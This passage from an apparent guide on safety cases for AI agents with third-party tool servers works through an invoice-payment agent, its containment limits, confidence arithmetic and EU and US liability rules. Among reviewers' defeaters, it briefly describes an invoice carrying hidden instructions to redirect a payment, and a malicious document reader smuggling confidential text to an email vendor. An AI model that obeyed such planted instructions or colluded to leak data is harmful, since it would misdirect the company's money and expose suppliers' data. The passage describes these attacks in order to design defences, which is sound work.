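The claim includes the model because the model's supplier may update it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that such updates undermine the usual assumption that a certified configuration does not change.

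**Sub-claims.** All four are of the fourth form:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The reader cannot connect to anything outside its sandbox | A test program in the same sandbox tried 40 addresses and reached none |
| 2. The ledger refuses any payment to an unlisted account, above the purchase order or beyond the daily limit | Two engineers read the code, and the ledger refused all 5,000 forbidden requests in a test |
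| 3. A wrapper writes each notice from the ledger's data and accepts no text from the model | Code review, and 1,000 failed attempts to add text |
| 4. The agent has no other way to pay or to contact the vendor | Only the ledger holds the bank credential, only the wrapper holds the vendor's, and the network refuses other connections |

The fourth sub-claim is easy to forget. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of an argument to be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are. Limits on the ledger and the wrapper limit the agent only if it has no other routes, and the argument needs separate evidence for that.

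A secondary claim uses the first and second forms: the reader in use is version 4.2.0, and it extracted the right amount from 1,996 of 2,000 past invoices. At 100 invoices a day, that error rate means about one wrong amount every five days before the ledger's check. The top claim doesn't depend on this figure, but the company needs it to judge how often the agent will pay a wrong amount within the limits.

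**Assumptions.** Each has an owner, and the real document would give a person's name beside the job title:

| Assumption | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on the approved list belong to the suppliers | Head of accounts payable | Phones the supplier on a known number before any change |
| The bank carries out the ledger's instructions and no others | Treasurer | Compares the bank statement with the ledger every day |
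| The sandbox and network rules stay as tested | Infrastructure manager | Repeats the forbidden connections every night |
| The email vendor does not misuse the three items it receives | Purchasing manager | None available |

The top claim needs only the first three. The fourth would support a further claim that suppliers' addresses stay confidential, which the company wants to make but can't. The author keeps the fourth in the table and marks it as unsupported.

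**Defeaters.** Reviewers raised four, and two of them changed the design:

- An invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. The ledger refuses unlisted accounts regardless of what the model has read, so this defeater fails.
- Two payments might arrive together. With €15,000 already paid that day, two requests for €4,000 could each produce a total of €19,000 and pass the check, although together they bring the total to €23,000. This breaks Huang's condition that the checked facts are still true when the call runs. The engineers changed the ledger to process one payment at a time.
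- The reader and the email vendor might cooperate. The first design quoted the supplier's own invoice number in each notice. A malicious reader could have put confidential text in that field, and the wrapper would have sent it to the vendor. The notice now carries the company's purchase order number, which comes from the ledger.
- Some notices might leave by an unknown route, or not leave at all. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, suggests dividing the number of expected events that appear in the log by the number expected, and taking the second number from an independent source. The ledger made 400 payments in a trial week, but the wrapper's log contained 392 notices, or 98%. Engineers traced the missing eight to a restart that had stopped the wrapper before it sent them.

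The top claim leaves several risks uncovered. A faulty or malicious reader could still cause wrong payments to approved suppliers, up to the daily limit of €20,000. If staff reconcile invoices once a week, the loss could reach €100,000 over five working days before anyone notices, and with monthly checks it could be about four times as much. The board should see the total for the whole period, since the daily figure sounds much smaller. The vendor could also write to suppliers in the company's name and ask them to send a refund elsewhere. Unless the company runs the model itself, the model's provider also sees every invoice, a risk that Ciliberto and colleagues warn about too.

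*Safety Management Guidance for Software Only Projects* (2014), from DE&S, the British defence ministry's procurement arm, includes a checklist for deciding whether software can be treated as harmless in its setting. Two of the questions are whether corrupt but credible data from the software could create a hazard and whether an error in the software could be the sole cause of one. A single "yes" means that the software needs a full assessment. If the reader reports a €1,900 invoice as €1,990, the figure is corrupt but credible. The ledger would catch the error only if the purchase order were for less than €1,990, so the company can't treat the reader as harmless.

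### Ten servers at 95% each

Suppose that, instead of relying on limits, an argument requires ten tool servers all to be sound, and its author is 95% confident in each. If the servers' failures are independent, the confidence in all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If they aren't independent, Bloomfield and Rushby add up the doubts to get the worst case:

1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

If an author is 95% confident that each of ten servers is sound, confidence in the whole set could be as low as 50%, because the 5% doubts add up in full when no two servers are ever unsound together. It stays at 95% if the servers are always sound or unsound together. An author who doesn't know how the failures are related can claim only 50%. To claim 95% for the whole set, the author would need 99.5% confidence in each server, which is far more than a deployer can establish about a closed server.

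Containment changes the calculation because the argument no longer depends on the servers being sound. If confidence in each of the invoice agent's four sub-claims is 95%, confidence that all four hold is about 81% if they are independent and at least 80% otherwise, before counting any doubt about the three assumptions. Connecting another contained server adds doubt only about whether its own limits hold. But if several servers share one gateway, a fault in the gateway can defeat the limits on all of them.

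These percentages are judgements, and multiplying them makes them look more precise than they are. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Bloomfield and Rushby's method mainly for comparisons, and leaves open whether it can give a meaningful absolute probability. It is sensible to use the numbers here for comparison too. They are good evidence that relying on ten trusted servers is worse than relying on four tested limits, but they do little to show that the invoice agent is 81% safe.

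### Excluding a server or containing it

The arithmetic favors leaving unverified servers out. Bishop and colleagues list "no SOUP at all" among the options at the architectural phase, for cases where the justification is too difficult. Leaving a server out shortens the argument, which no longer has to cover the publisher, the updates or the unexplained network traffic. But the company then has to write a replacement or do without the tool. Its own code will have faults too, and employees who miss the tool may connect it without telling anyone.

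In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues give guidance for British defence projects on missing information that weakens a safety claim. They call such a gap an assurance deficit and sort deficits into three classes. A deficit is intolerable if nothing could justify its possible effect, and broadly acceptable if the effect is negligible. Anything in between is tolerable only if the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit.

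By this test the invoice company should keep the document reader. Writing a good one would take months, the sandbox keeps it off the network, and the ledger limits the damage its errors can do. The email server is harder to justify. It sends a fixed notice with three items, and in a few days a programmer could replace it with a short program that passes the notice to a mail provider. The mail provider would still handle the addresses, but the server's vendor would not, and the company would control the program that writes to its suppliers. The work isn't out of proportion to that benefit, so the doubt about the vendor doesn't count as tolerable.

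As a general rule, a deployer should exclude a third-party server if the argument depends on the server doing nothing beyond its description. If it is enough to limit the harm the server can cause, and the tool remains useful under that limit, containment is a reasonable choice.

### Whether an assumption hides the gap

Critics can object that writing "we assume the vendor behaves well" makes the gap look acceptable without closing it. An author could support any claim by adding enough assumptions, and readers of a summary would never see them.

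The objection is right about summaries. If a summary claims that suppliers' data stays confidential, but the assumption that the vendor is honest appears only on page 40, the claim will mislead most readers. Putting the assumption in the claim itself fixes this, as in "suppliers' addresses stay confidential if the email vendor does not misuse them". Few boards would find that wording reassuring, and rightly so.

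Stating an assumption explicitly in the argument keeps the gap visible and limits the confidence an author can report. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking a gap with a side claim that means "something missing here" and has no evidence beneath it. They accept this only while the work is unfinished. By the end, somebody must have examined each remaining doubt and made a conscious decision about it. A claim that depends on the vendor's honesty can be no more certain than that honesty, so an author who is only 50% sure the vendor is honest can't report 95% confidence in the claim.

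Huang takes a similar approach to test records, classing each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Checks flagged 407 of 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent. Huang doesn't count the other 49 as compliant, because they may contain faults that no check covers. The vendor's honesty should likewise be classed as unaddressed, because no check covers it.

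Assumptions about an outsider's good behaviour also differ from most others because nobody can measure them. The infrastructure manager can test the sandbox every night, but the purchasing manager has no equivalent test. An author should therefore treat an assumption of good behaviour as an accepted risk, and record who accepted it and until when. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that arguments for agents also track changes in assumptions, remaining unknowns and the events that invalidate a claim. The next section discusses what the owner of such an assumption owes to others, which is partly a legal question.

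### Questions for a reviewer

Menon and colleagues expect a reviewer to check that the author has justified every assumption, searched for evidence against the argument and used trustworthy, varied evidence. For an agent with third-party tools, that leads to questions such as these:

1. Which versions, dates and uses does the top claim cover? DE&S's guidance withdraws a finding of harmlessness after any change of use, and the same rule is sensible here.
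2. Which of the four forms does each claim about a tool server take, and is the evidence of the right kind for it?
3. How likely would the same evidence be if the claim were false?
4. Does every relevant call pass through the limit, and who has tried to get around it?
5. What shows that the list of tools, credentials and network routes is complete?
6. Do several pieces of evidence come from the same source, such as one scanner or one registry?
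7. Which assumptions can nobody check, and who accepted the risk?
8. What did the author find when trying to prove the argument wrong? "Nothing" may mean that the search was short.
9. How much harm could occur before anyone noticed, and not only in one day?
10. Why does the system need this server at all?
11. If the vendor replaced its software tonight, which claims would still be true tomorrow?

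The last question is best put in person to whoever will approve the system. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain an argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, because AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody in the organisation understands. The person approving the invoice agent should be able to answer, without looking anything up, that the payment limits would still hold and that the company would know no more than before about what the vendor does with the addresses of the company's suppliers.

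## Settling who answers for a tool

In the invoice company, the purchasing manager owns the assumption that the email vendor doesn't misuse suppliers' addresses. But the manager can't make the vendor supply evidence, repair its server or compensate anyone. Contracts and laws often give these jobs to different parties:

- Evidence: somebody has to show how the tool behaves.
- Action: when a fault appears, somebody has to warn users, fix it or switch the tool off.
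- Payment: somebody has to compensate the people it harmed.

An assurance argument depends mainly on evidence and action, since a vendor's promise to pay is no evidence of how its server behaves.

### What each party promises and disclaims

Two sets of OpenAI terms cover much of the market for ChatGPT's tools. The *App Developer Terms* (2025) bind publishers, including those who connect a tool server, and the *Service terms* (2026) bind users. Anthropic has terms for publishers in its directory, and the MCP Registry (2025) has terms for everyone who uses it.

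| Party | Promises | Disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | To OpenAI: reasonable security and prompt notice of breaches. To Anthropic: accurate information and careful investigation of reported flaws | Whatever its own terms with users exclude |
| Official registry | Nothing about the servers it lists | It is "not responsible for any MCP servers or Registry Data" |
| Marketplace | Nothing, though OpenAI and Anthropic may review or remove a tool | Any duty to monitor tools |
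| Maker of the agent application | OpenAI promises publishers reasonable security for its own services | Responsibility for data once it reaches a third party's application |
| Model developer | OpenAI protects business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property | Output that comes from third-party content |
| Deployer | Under OpenAI's terms, oversight suited to the task | Little, because its customers never agreed to any of these terms |

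OpenAI and Anthropic each appear in three rows, as marketplace, application maker and model developer, so a deployer with a complaint should work out which of these roles it concerns.

Publishers make their promises to the marketplaces, not to deployers. If an email server leaks data, its publisher must tell OpenAI promptly, but the developer terms don't require either of them to tell the company whose email leaked. A deployer usually can't enforce a contract between two other parties. The publisher must also cover OpenAI's losses if somebody sues over the app, while OpenAI's liability to the publisher is capped at $100. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives publishers a deadline for fixing a flaw.

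OpenAI checks a publisher's identity and tools before listing an app in its directory, but its user terms describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI". OpenAI doesn't guarantee the results of its checks, so an author can't present it as answerable for the tool in an assurance argument.

Some terms also rule out uses that a deployer may intend. Developers who publish apps through OpenAI promise that their apps will not process payment card data or health information protected under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. An American hospital that sends appointment letters through such an app would probably be giving it protected health information. The MCP Registry's terms forbid developers to use it where its failure could lead to death, injury or environmental damage, so a safety argument shouldn't depend on the registry being available or correct.

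The application maker may have evidence that no one else has. Anthropic logs the inputs and replies of tool calls, which could show what an email server received, though not whether the server sent a hidden copy. A deployer should find out before an incident whether it can get these records. Anthropic also stores the login tokens for remote servers. If a server doesn't specify the permissions it needs, Claude requests those that the server's login service publishes, which may be broader than necessary. In that case, both the application and the publisher have contributed to the damage a leak can do.

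OpenAI makes users of Dots, its personal agents, responsible for the actions the agents take and the content they share. This settles responsibility between OpenAI and the user, but a customer whose data leaked can still bring a claim against whoever the law holds responsible.

### Evidence under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Of the laws discussed here, the Act comes closest to requiring a tool's publisher to supply evidence.

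It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that tells customers about late orders is unlikely to be one. It applies to the system's provider, meaning whoever develops the system or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer can become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. A company that connects a general office assistant to its recruitment files and lets it rank applicants could therefore become the provider without writing any software.

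The rule also exempts publishers who make their tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes these as the only exempt suppliers. Recital 89, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, encourages but doesn't oblige them to publish documentation. That is reasonable for an unpaid developer, but many tool servers are open source, so the provider of a high-risk agent may have no right to evidence from the suppliers it knows least about. A vendor that charges for a hosted server built from open-source code would probably find it harder to claim the exemption, because it also supplies a service.

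Finally, the duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether replacing a tool server counts as a significant change will probably depend on what the tool does.

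The amendment also made breaches of the written-agreement rule punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new wording covers "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers and distributors but doesn't mention component suppliers, so a publisher that only supplies a tool might argue that it can't be fined.

### Reporting faults under the Cyber Resilience Act

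The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its Article 13(5), reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report faults since 11 September 2026.

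The reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable:

- Within 24 hours of learning of the problem, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours, it sends general information and a first assessment.
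- It sends a final report no later than 14 days after a fix for an exploited flaw is available, or within a month of the 72-hour report for an incident.

These reports go to national response teams and to ENISA. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users under Article 14(8). A recipient deliberately hidden in an email tool may not fit the usual idea of a flaw, but ENISA's description of a severe incident includes loss of confidentiality.

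A manufacturer also has to report some flaws in other people's code. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the European Commission's guidance says the duty covers a flaw in a third-party component that the product contains, but only if attackers have exploited the flaw in that product. If an assistant comes with a built-in email server and attackers exploit a flaw in the built-in server, the assistant's maker has to report it. If a clerk connects the same server later, the maker probably has no such duty, because the product as sold didn't contain the server.

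Who answers for a remote server is less certain. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the consultancy Thomas Murray, explains that the guidance separates remote processing that belongs to a product from outside dependencies and third-party components. An unrelated vendor's email server looks more like an outside dependency of the assistant. If that vendor sells only access to a website or service, and no software, it may fall outside the Act. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could decide differently.

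Open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, must report problems to the extent that they take part in development. An individual who publishes a free server as a hobby is normally neither a steward nor a manufacturer. A company that only uses an agent isn't a manufacturer either, so it benefits from other people's reports but doesn't have to make any under this Act.

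### Compensation in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product and covers makers of both components and finished products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so details may differ between countries.

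The maker of an agent application can be liable for a defective component that it integrated or agreed to connect. But under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. Supporting MCP therefore shouldn't make an application's maker liable for every server that users connect to it. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the result.

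The directive gives little help to victims of a leak. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of private data. Copying an email neither destroys nor corrupts it, and the recitals exclude claims based on a privacy infringement alone. The directive would matter much more if a medical tool returned the wrong dose and a patient was hurt.

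Data protection law is better suited to a leak. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides why and how to use customers' data is the controller, and a vendor that handles the data for it is a processor. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and must normally report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Customers can claim compensation from a controller whose violation of the rules harmed them. The controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible, which is hard if it never examined the tool. A company that has paid the compensation in full can try to recover the vendor's share.

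### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 25 or the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a publisher's false claim that its server keeps data private. Every state has a data breach notification law, which typically requires the business that owns the data to tell the people affected, and a vendor that holds the data to tell the business.

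Compensation depends heavily on contracts and state law. States differ on when software counts as a product, and courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss if a contract covers the matter. In a dispute between two businesses, a disclaimer or liability cap therefore often determines how much the harmed business recovers.

It is unclear whether any court has decided a claim about a third-party tool that an agent used, so an author shouldn't assume that a precedent exists in either direction. In a loosely comparable case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from the chatbot on its own website and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself. The decision supports holding deployers responsible to their customers, but it doesn't settle whether a deployer can recover the money from a tool's publisher.

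Precedents may also be slow to appear because many disputes never reach a public court. OpenAI's developer terms, for example, require private arbitration for most disputes with publishers unless the publisher opts out in time.

### One leak, three ways of getting the tool

Suppose a company in the EU discovers that its email server has copied messages to 20,000 customers. Notifying them, answering their questions and paying compensation costs €40 per customer, or €800,000 in total. Who pays depends largely on how the company obtained the server.

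The company installed the server, a free package from an anonymous publisher, from a public registry, as users of postmark-mcp did. The publisher may have broken criminal and data protection law, but nobody can find him. The registry disclaims responsibility, and the assistant's maker only provided a way to connect. The company chose the package, so it has to uninstall it, report the breach and bear the €800,000. If the assistant's maker had bundled the package with its product, the company would have a solvent business to pursue, subject to the terms of that sale.

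**A paid vendor under contract** provides the company's remote server for €500 a month, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The company can therefore recover only €6,000 of the €800,000 loss. If it had negotiated a separate €500,000 limit for data breaches, it would bear €300,000, provided that the vendor could pay. The limit doesn't bind customers, who can also claim against the vendor if it broke its own duties as a processor.

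A clerk may find a tool server online, accept its terms and connect it to the company's office assistant. OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for adding custom apps, and Anthropic warns users that custom connectors link to unverified services. The company's own customers will still hold it responsible, because the clerk was doing the company's work with the company's data. Any claim against the server's publisher depends on the terms the clerk accepted, which the company's legal department has not read.

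| | Anonymous package | Paid vendor | Tool a clerk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the leak | Only the company's own inspection | The vendor's reports and the company's tests | Probably none |
| Action after it | The company uninstalls the server | The vendor repairs it, and the company can switch it off | Whoever notices first, since notices may go only to the clerk |
| Payment | The company, €800,000 | The vendor €6,000 and the company €794,000 | The company, unless the publisher's terms allow a claim |
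| Another solvent party within reach | None | The vendor, until its money runs out | Uncertain |

The clerk's tool is the easiest of the three to prevent. Anthropic says that on its Team and Enterprise plans, an owner adds a connector for the organisation before members connect to it, so the company can ask for evidence first. A private person who adds a tool to a personal assistant has no such protection and may be both the deployer and the victim. Consumer law may override some of the disclaimers, but it can't identify an anonymous publisher.

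### Contract terms that produce evidence

A deployer can't negotiate these terms through a marketplace. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its directory terms for standard listings, and Anthropic sets no specific service levels for listed servers. A company that needs more has to make its own agreement with the vendor. Four terms are particularly useful for an assurance argument:

| Term | A workable version | What it adds to the argument | Where it stops |
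|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | 30 days' notice of new code, tool definitions, addresses or subcontractors, or 24 hours after an urgent fix | The author knows when to repeat tests | A dishonest vendor can stay silent |
| Audit rights | A yearly inspection of the running code, mail logs and outgoing connections by an auditor the company chooses | Evidence from inside a closed server | It describes the days of the audit |
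| Incident reporting | Notice to a named mailbox within 24 hours of a suspected leak, with the versions and dates affected | A time limit on how long the company keeps using a server the vendor knows is faulty | The vendor has to notice the leak |
| Version retention | The old version stays available for 30 days after a change, and the vendor keeps a copy for a year | Time to test the new version, and something to examine after an incident | The vendor has to show which version it actually ran |

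Notice needs to cover changes to a server's address as well as to its code. Anthropic explains that when a vendor changes its server's address in Anthropic's directory, existing connections keep using the old address and appear under "Custom" instead of as directory connectors. Nothing stops working, so a company could easily miss the change. If the vendor later let the old domain expire, the company's assistant would still send email there.

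At 1,000 emails a day, a vendor that waits five days to disclose a leak exposes up to 5,000 more messages than one that discloses it immediately. The contract should count the reporting deadline from when the vendor first suspects a leak, because confirming the cause can take weeks.

An audit right provides no evidence until someone uses it. Many small companies will never send an auditor, and a large vendor may refuse individual visits and offer every customer the same report instead. The shared report can be acceptable if it covers the email server itself, names the version and describes what the auditor tested. A report on the vendor's password policy, for example, doesn't support a claim about hidden recipients.

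A buyer could borrow wording from the AI Act. When another business turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid this by clearly ruling out high-risk use from the start. The rule covers AI systems, not ordinary tool servers, but a vendor would struggle to call the same requests unreasonable. The EU's AI Office may also publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts with tool suppliers.

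### Deployers or marketplaces

The case for making deployers responsible is that they decide what a tool can damage. A deployer chooses the server's credentials, data and limits and, unlike a marketplace, knows whether the server will send lunch menus or medical letters. If somebody else always paid for the damage, the deployer would have less reason to contain the server or leave it out.

Most deployers can't examine a remote server, and those who can examine a local one repeat each other's work. If 500 companies each spend six person-days reading the same code, they spend 3,000 person-days on a job that a marketplace could do once. The marketplace can also require information from publishers before listing their tools, compare many publishers, and remove a bad tool for everyone. It profits from a large catalogue, so it should bear some of the cost of checking it.

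Full marketplace liability would also have drawbacks. A marketplace that had to pay for every leak would probably list only large vendors, and an open registry run by volunteers might close. Users would then find servers through search engines, where nobody checks them. A marketplace also can't monitor code that runs on a publisher's machines, as OpenAI's comparison of tool definitions illustrates.

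It makes more sense to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The publisher should answer for the code, and the deployer for the purpose, the permissions and the containment. The marketplace should answer for the checks it advertises and for warning users when it removes a dangerous tool. Such a warning would take little effort, because a marketplace that manages the connections knows who has them, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises one in its publisher terms. Under this division, an anonymous package still has no solvent publisher to answer for its code. The deployer has to bear that risk, because it is the only party that could have refused the package.

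Under the Product Liability Directive, a platform where consumers buy from traders can be liable for a defective product if it gives the impression that it supplies the product itself and then fails to name a responsible business within a month of a request. This rule doesn't help a company that installs a free server, but it gives platforms a reason to know who their publishers are.

### Certification and insurance

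A certificate is useful evidence if it covers the property the argument needs. Many certificates for software vendors concern how the organisation manages security, so they make careless handling of email less likely but don't show where the server sends it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, software sold in the EU will carry a CE mark. Manufacturers of ordinary products may do the assessment themselves, so the mark on an email server could rest on the publisher's own assessment.

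*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a small company that makes a wildfire monitoring system and has to assemble its own proof from scattered design documents, test reports and internal records. The researchers used an AI agent to draft 70 assurance cases from the company's files. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) pointed to a source. The other 49 may reveal gaps in the documentation. The count measures how much of the evidence a reader can trace, not whether it is correct, so a polished file from a publisher still needs checking.

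Open-source servers may eventually get their own certificates. Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) reproduces a provision of the Cyber Resilience Act that allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software. Developers, users and other third parties could request an assessment. If 500 companies depend on the same unpaid developer's server, they could share the cost of assessing it.

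Outside assessment of whole agents is also developing. The July amendment to the AI Act lists agentic AI among the technologies for which an assessment body can seek approval. Such a body would examine a high-risk system and its tools together. As with any other review, its certificate would need a rule for what happens when a remote server changes.

Insurance settles who pays and can indirectly improve the evidence. An insurer may ask for an inventory of tools, proof of containment or a tested way of switching servers off, and charge more if the company has none of these. The policy itself doesn't show whether the server leaks, so it belongs in the company's plan for bearing losses, not in the evidence for a confidentiality claim.

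A vendor's insurance policy may exclude the vendor's own deliberate wrongdoing, such as adding a hidden recipient. The policy's total limit also matters, because one fault in a shared server can affect every customer at once. Suppose the vendor has €2 million of cover for the whole year and a fault like Asana's affects 1,000 companies. The policy would pay each company an average of €2,000, even if each contract promised up to €500,000. The deployer should ask how many other customers share the limit, and check whether its own policy covers leaks at a supplier and tools that employees added without permission.
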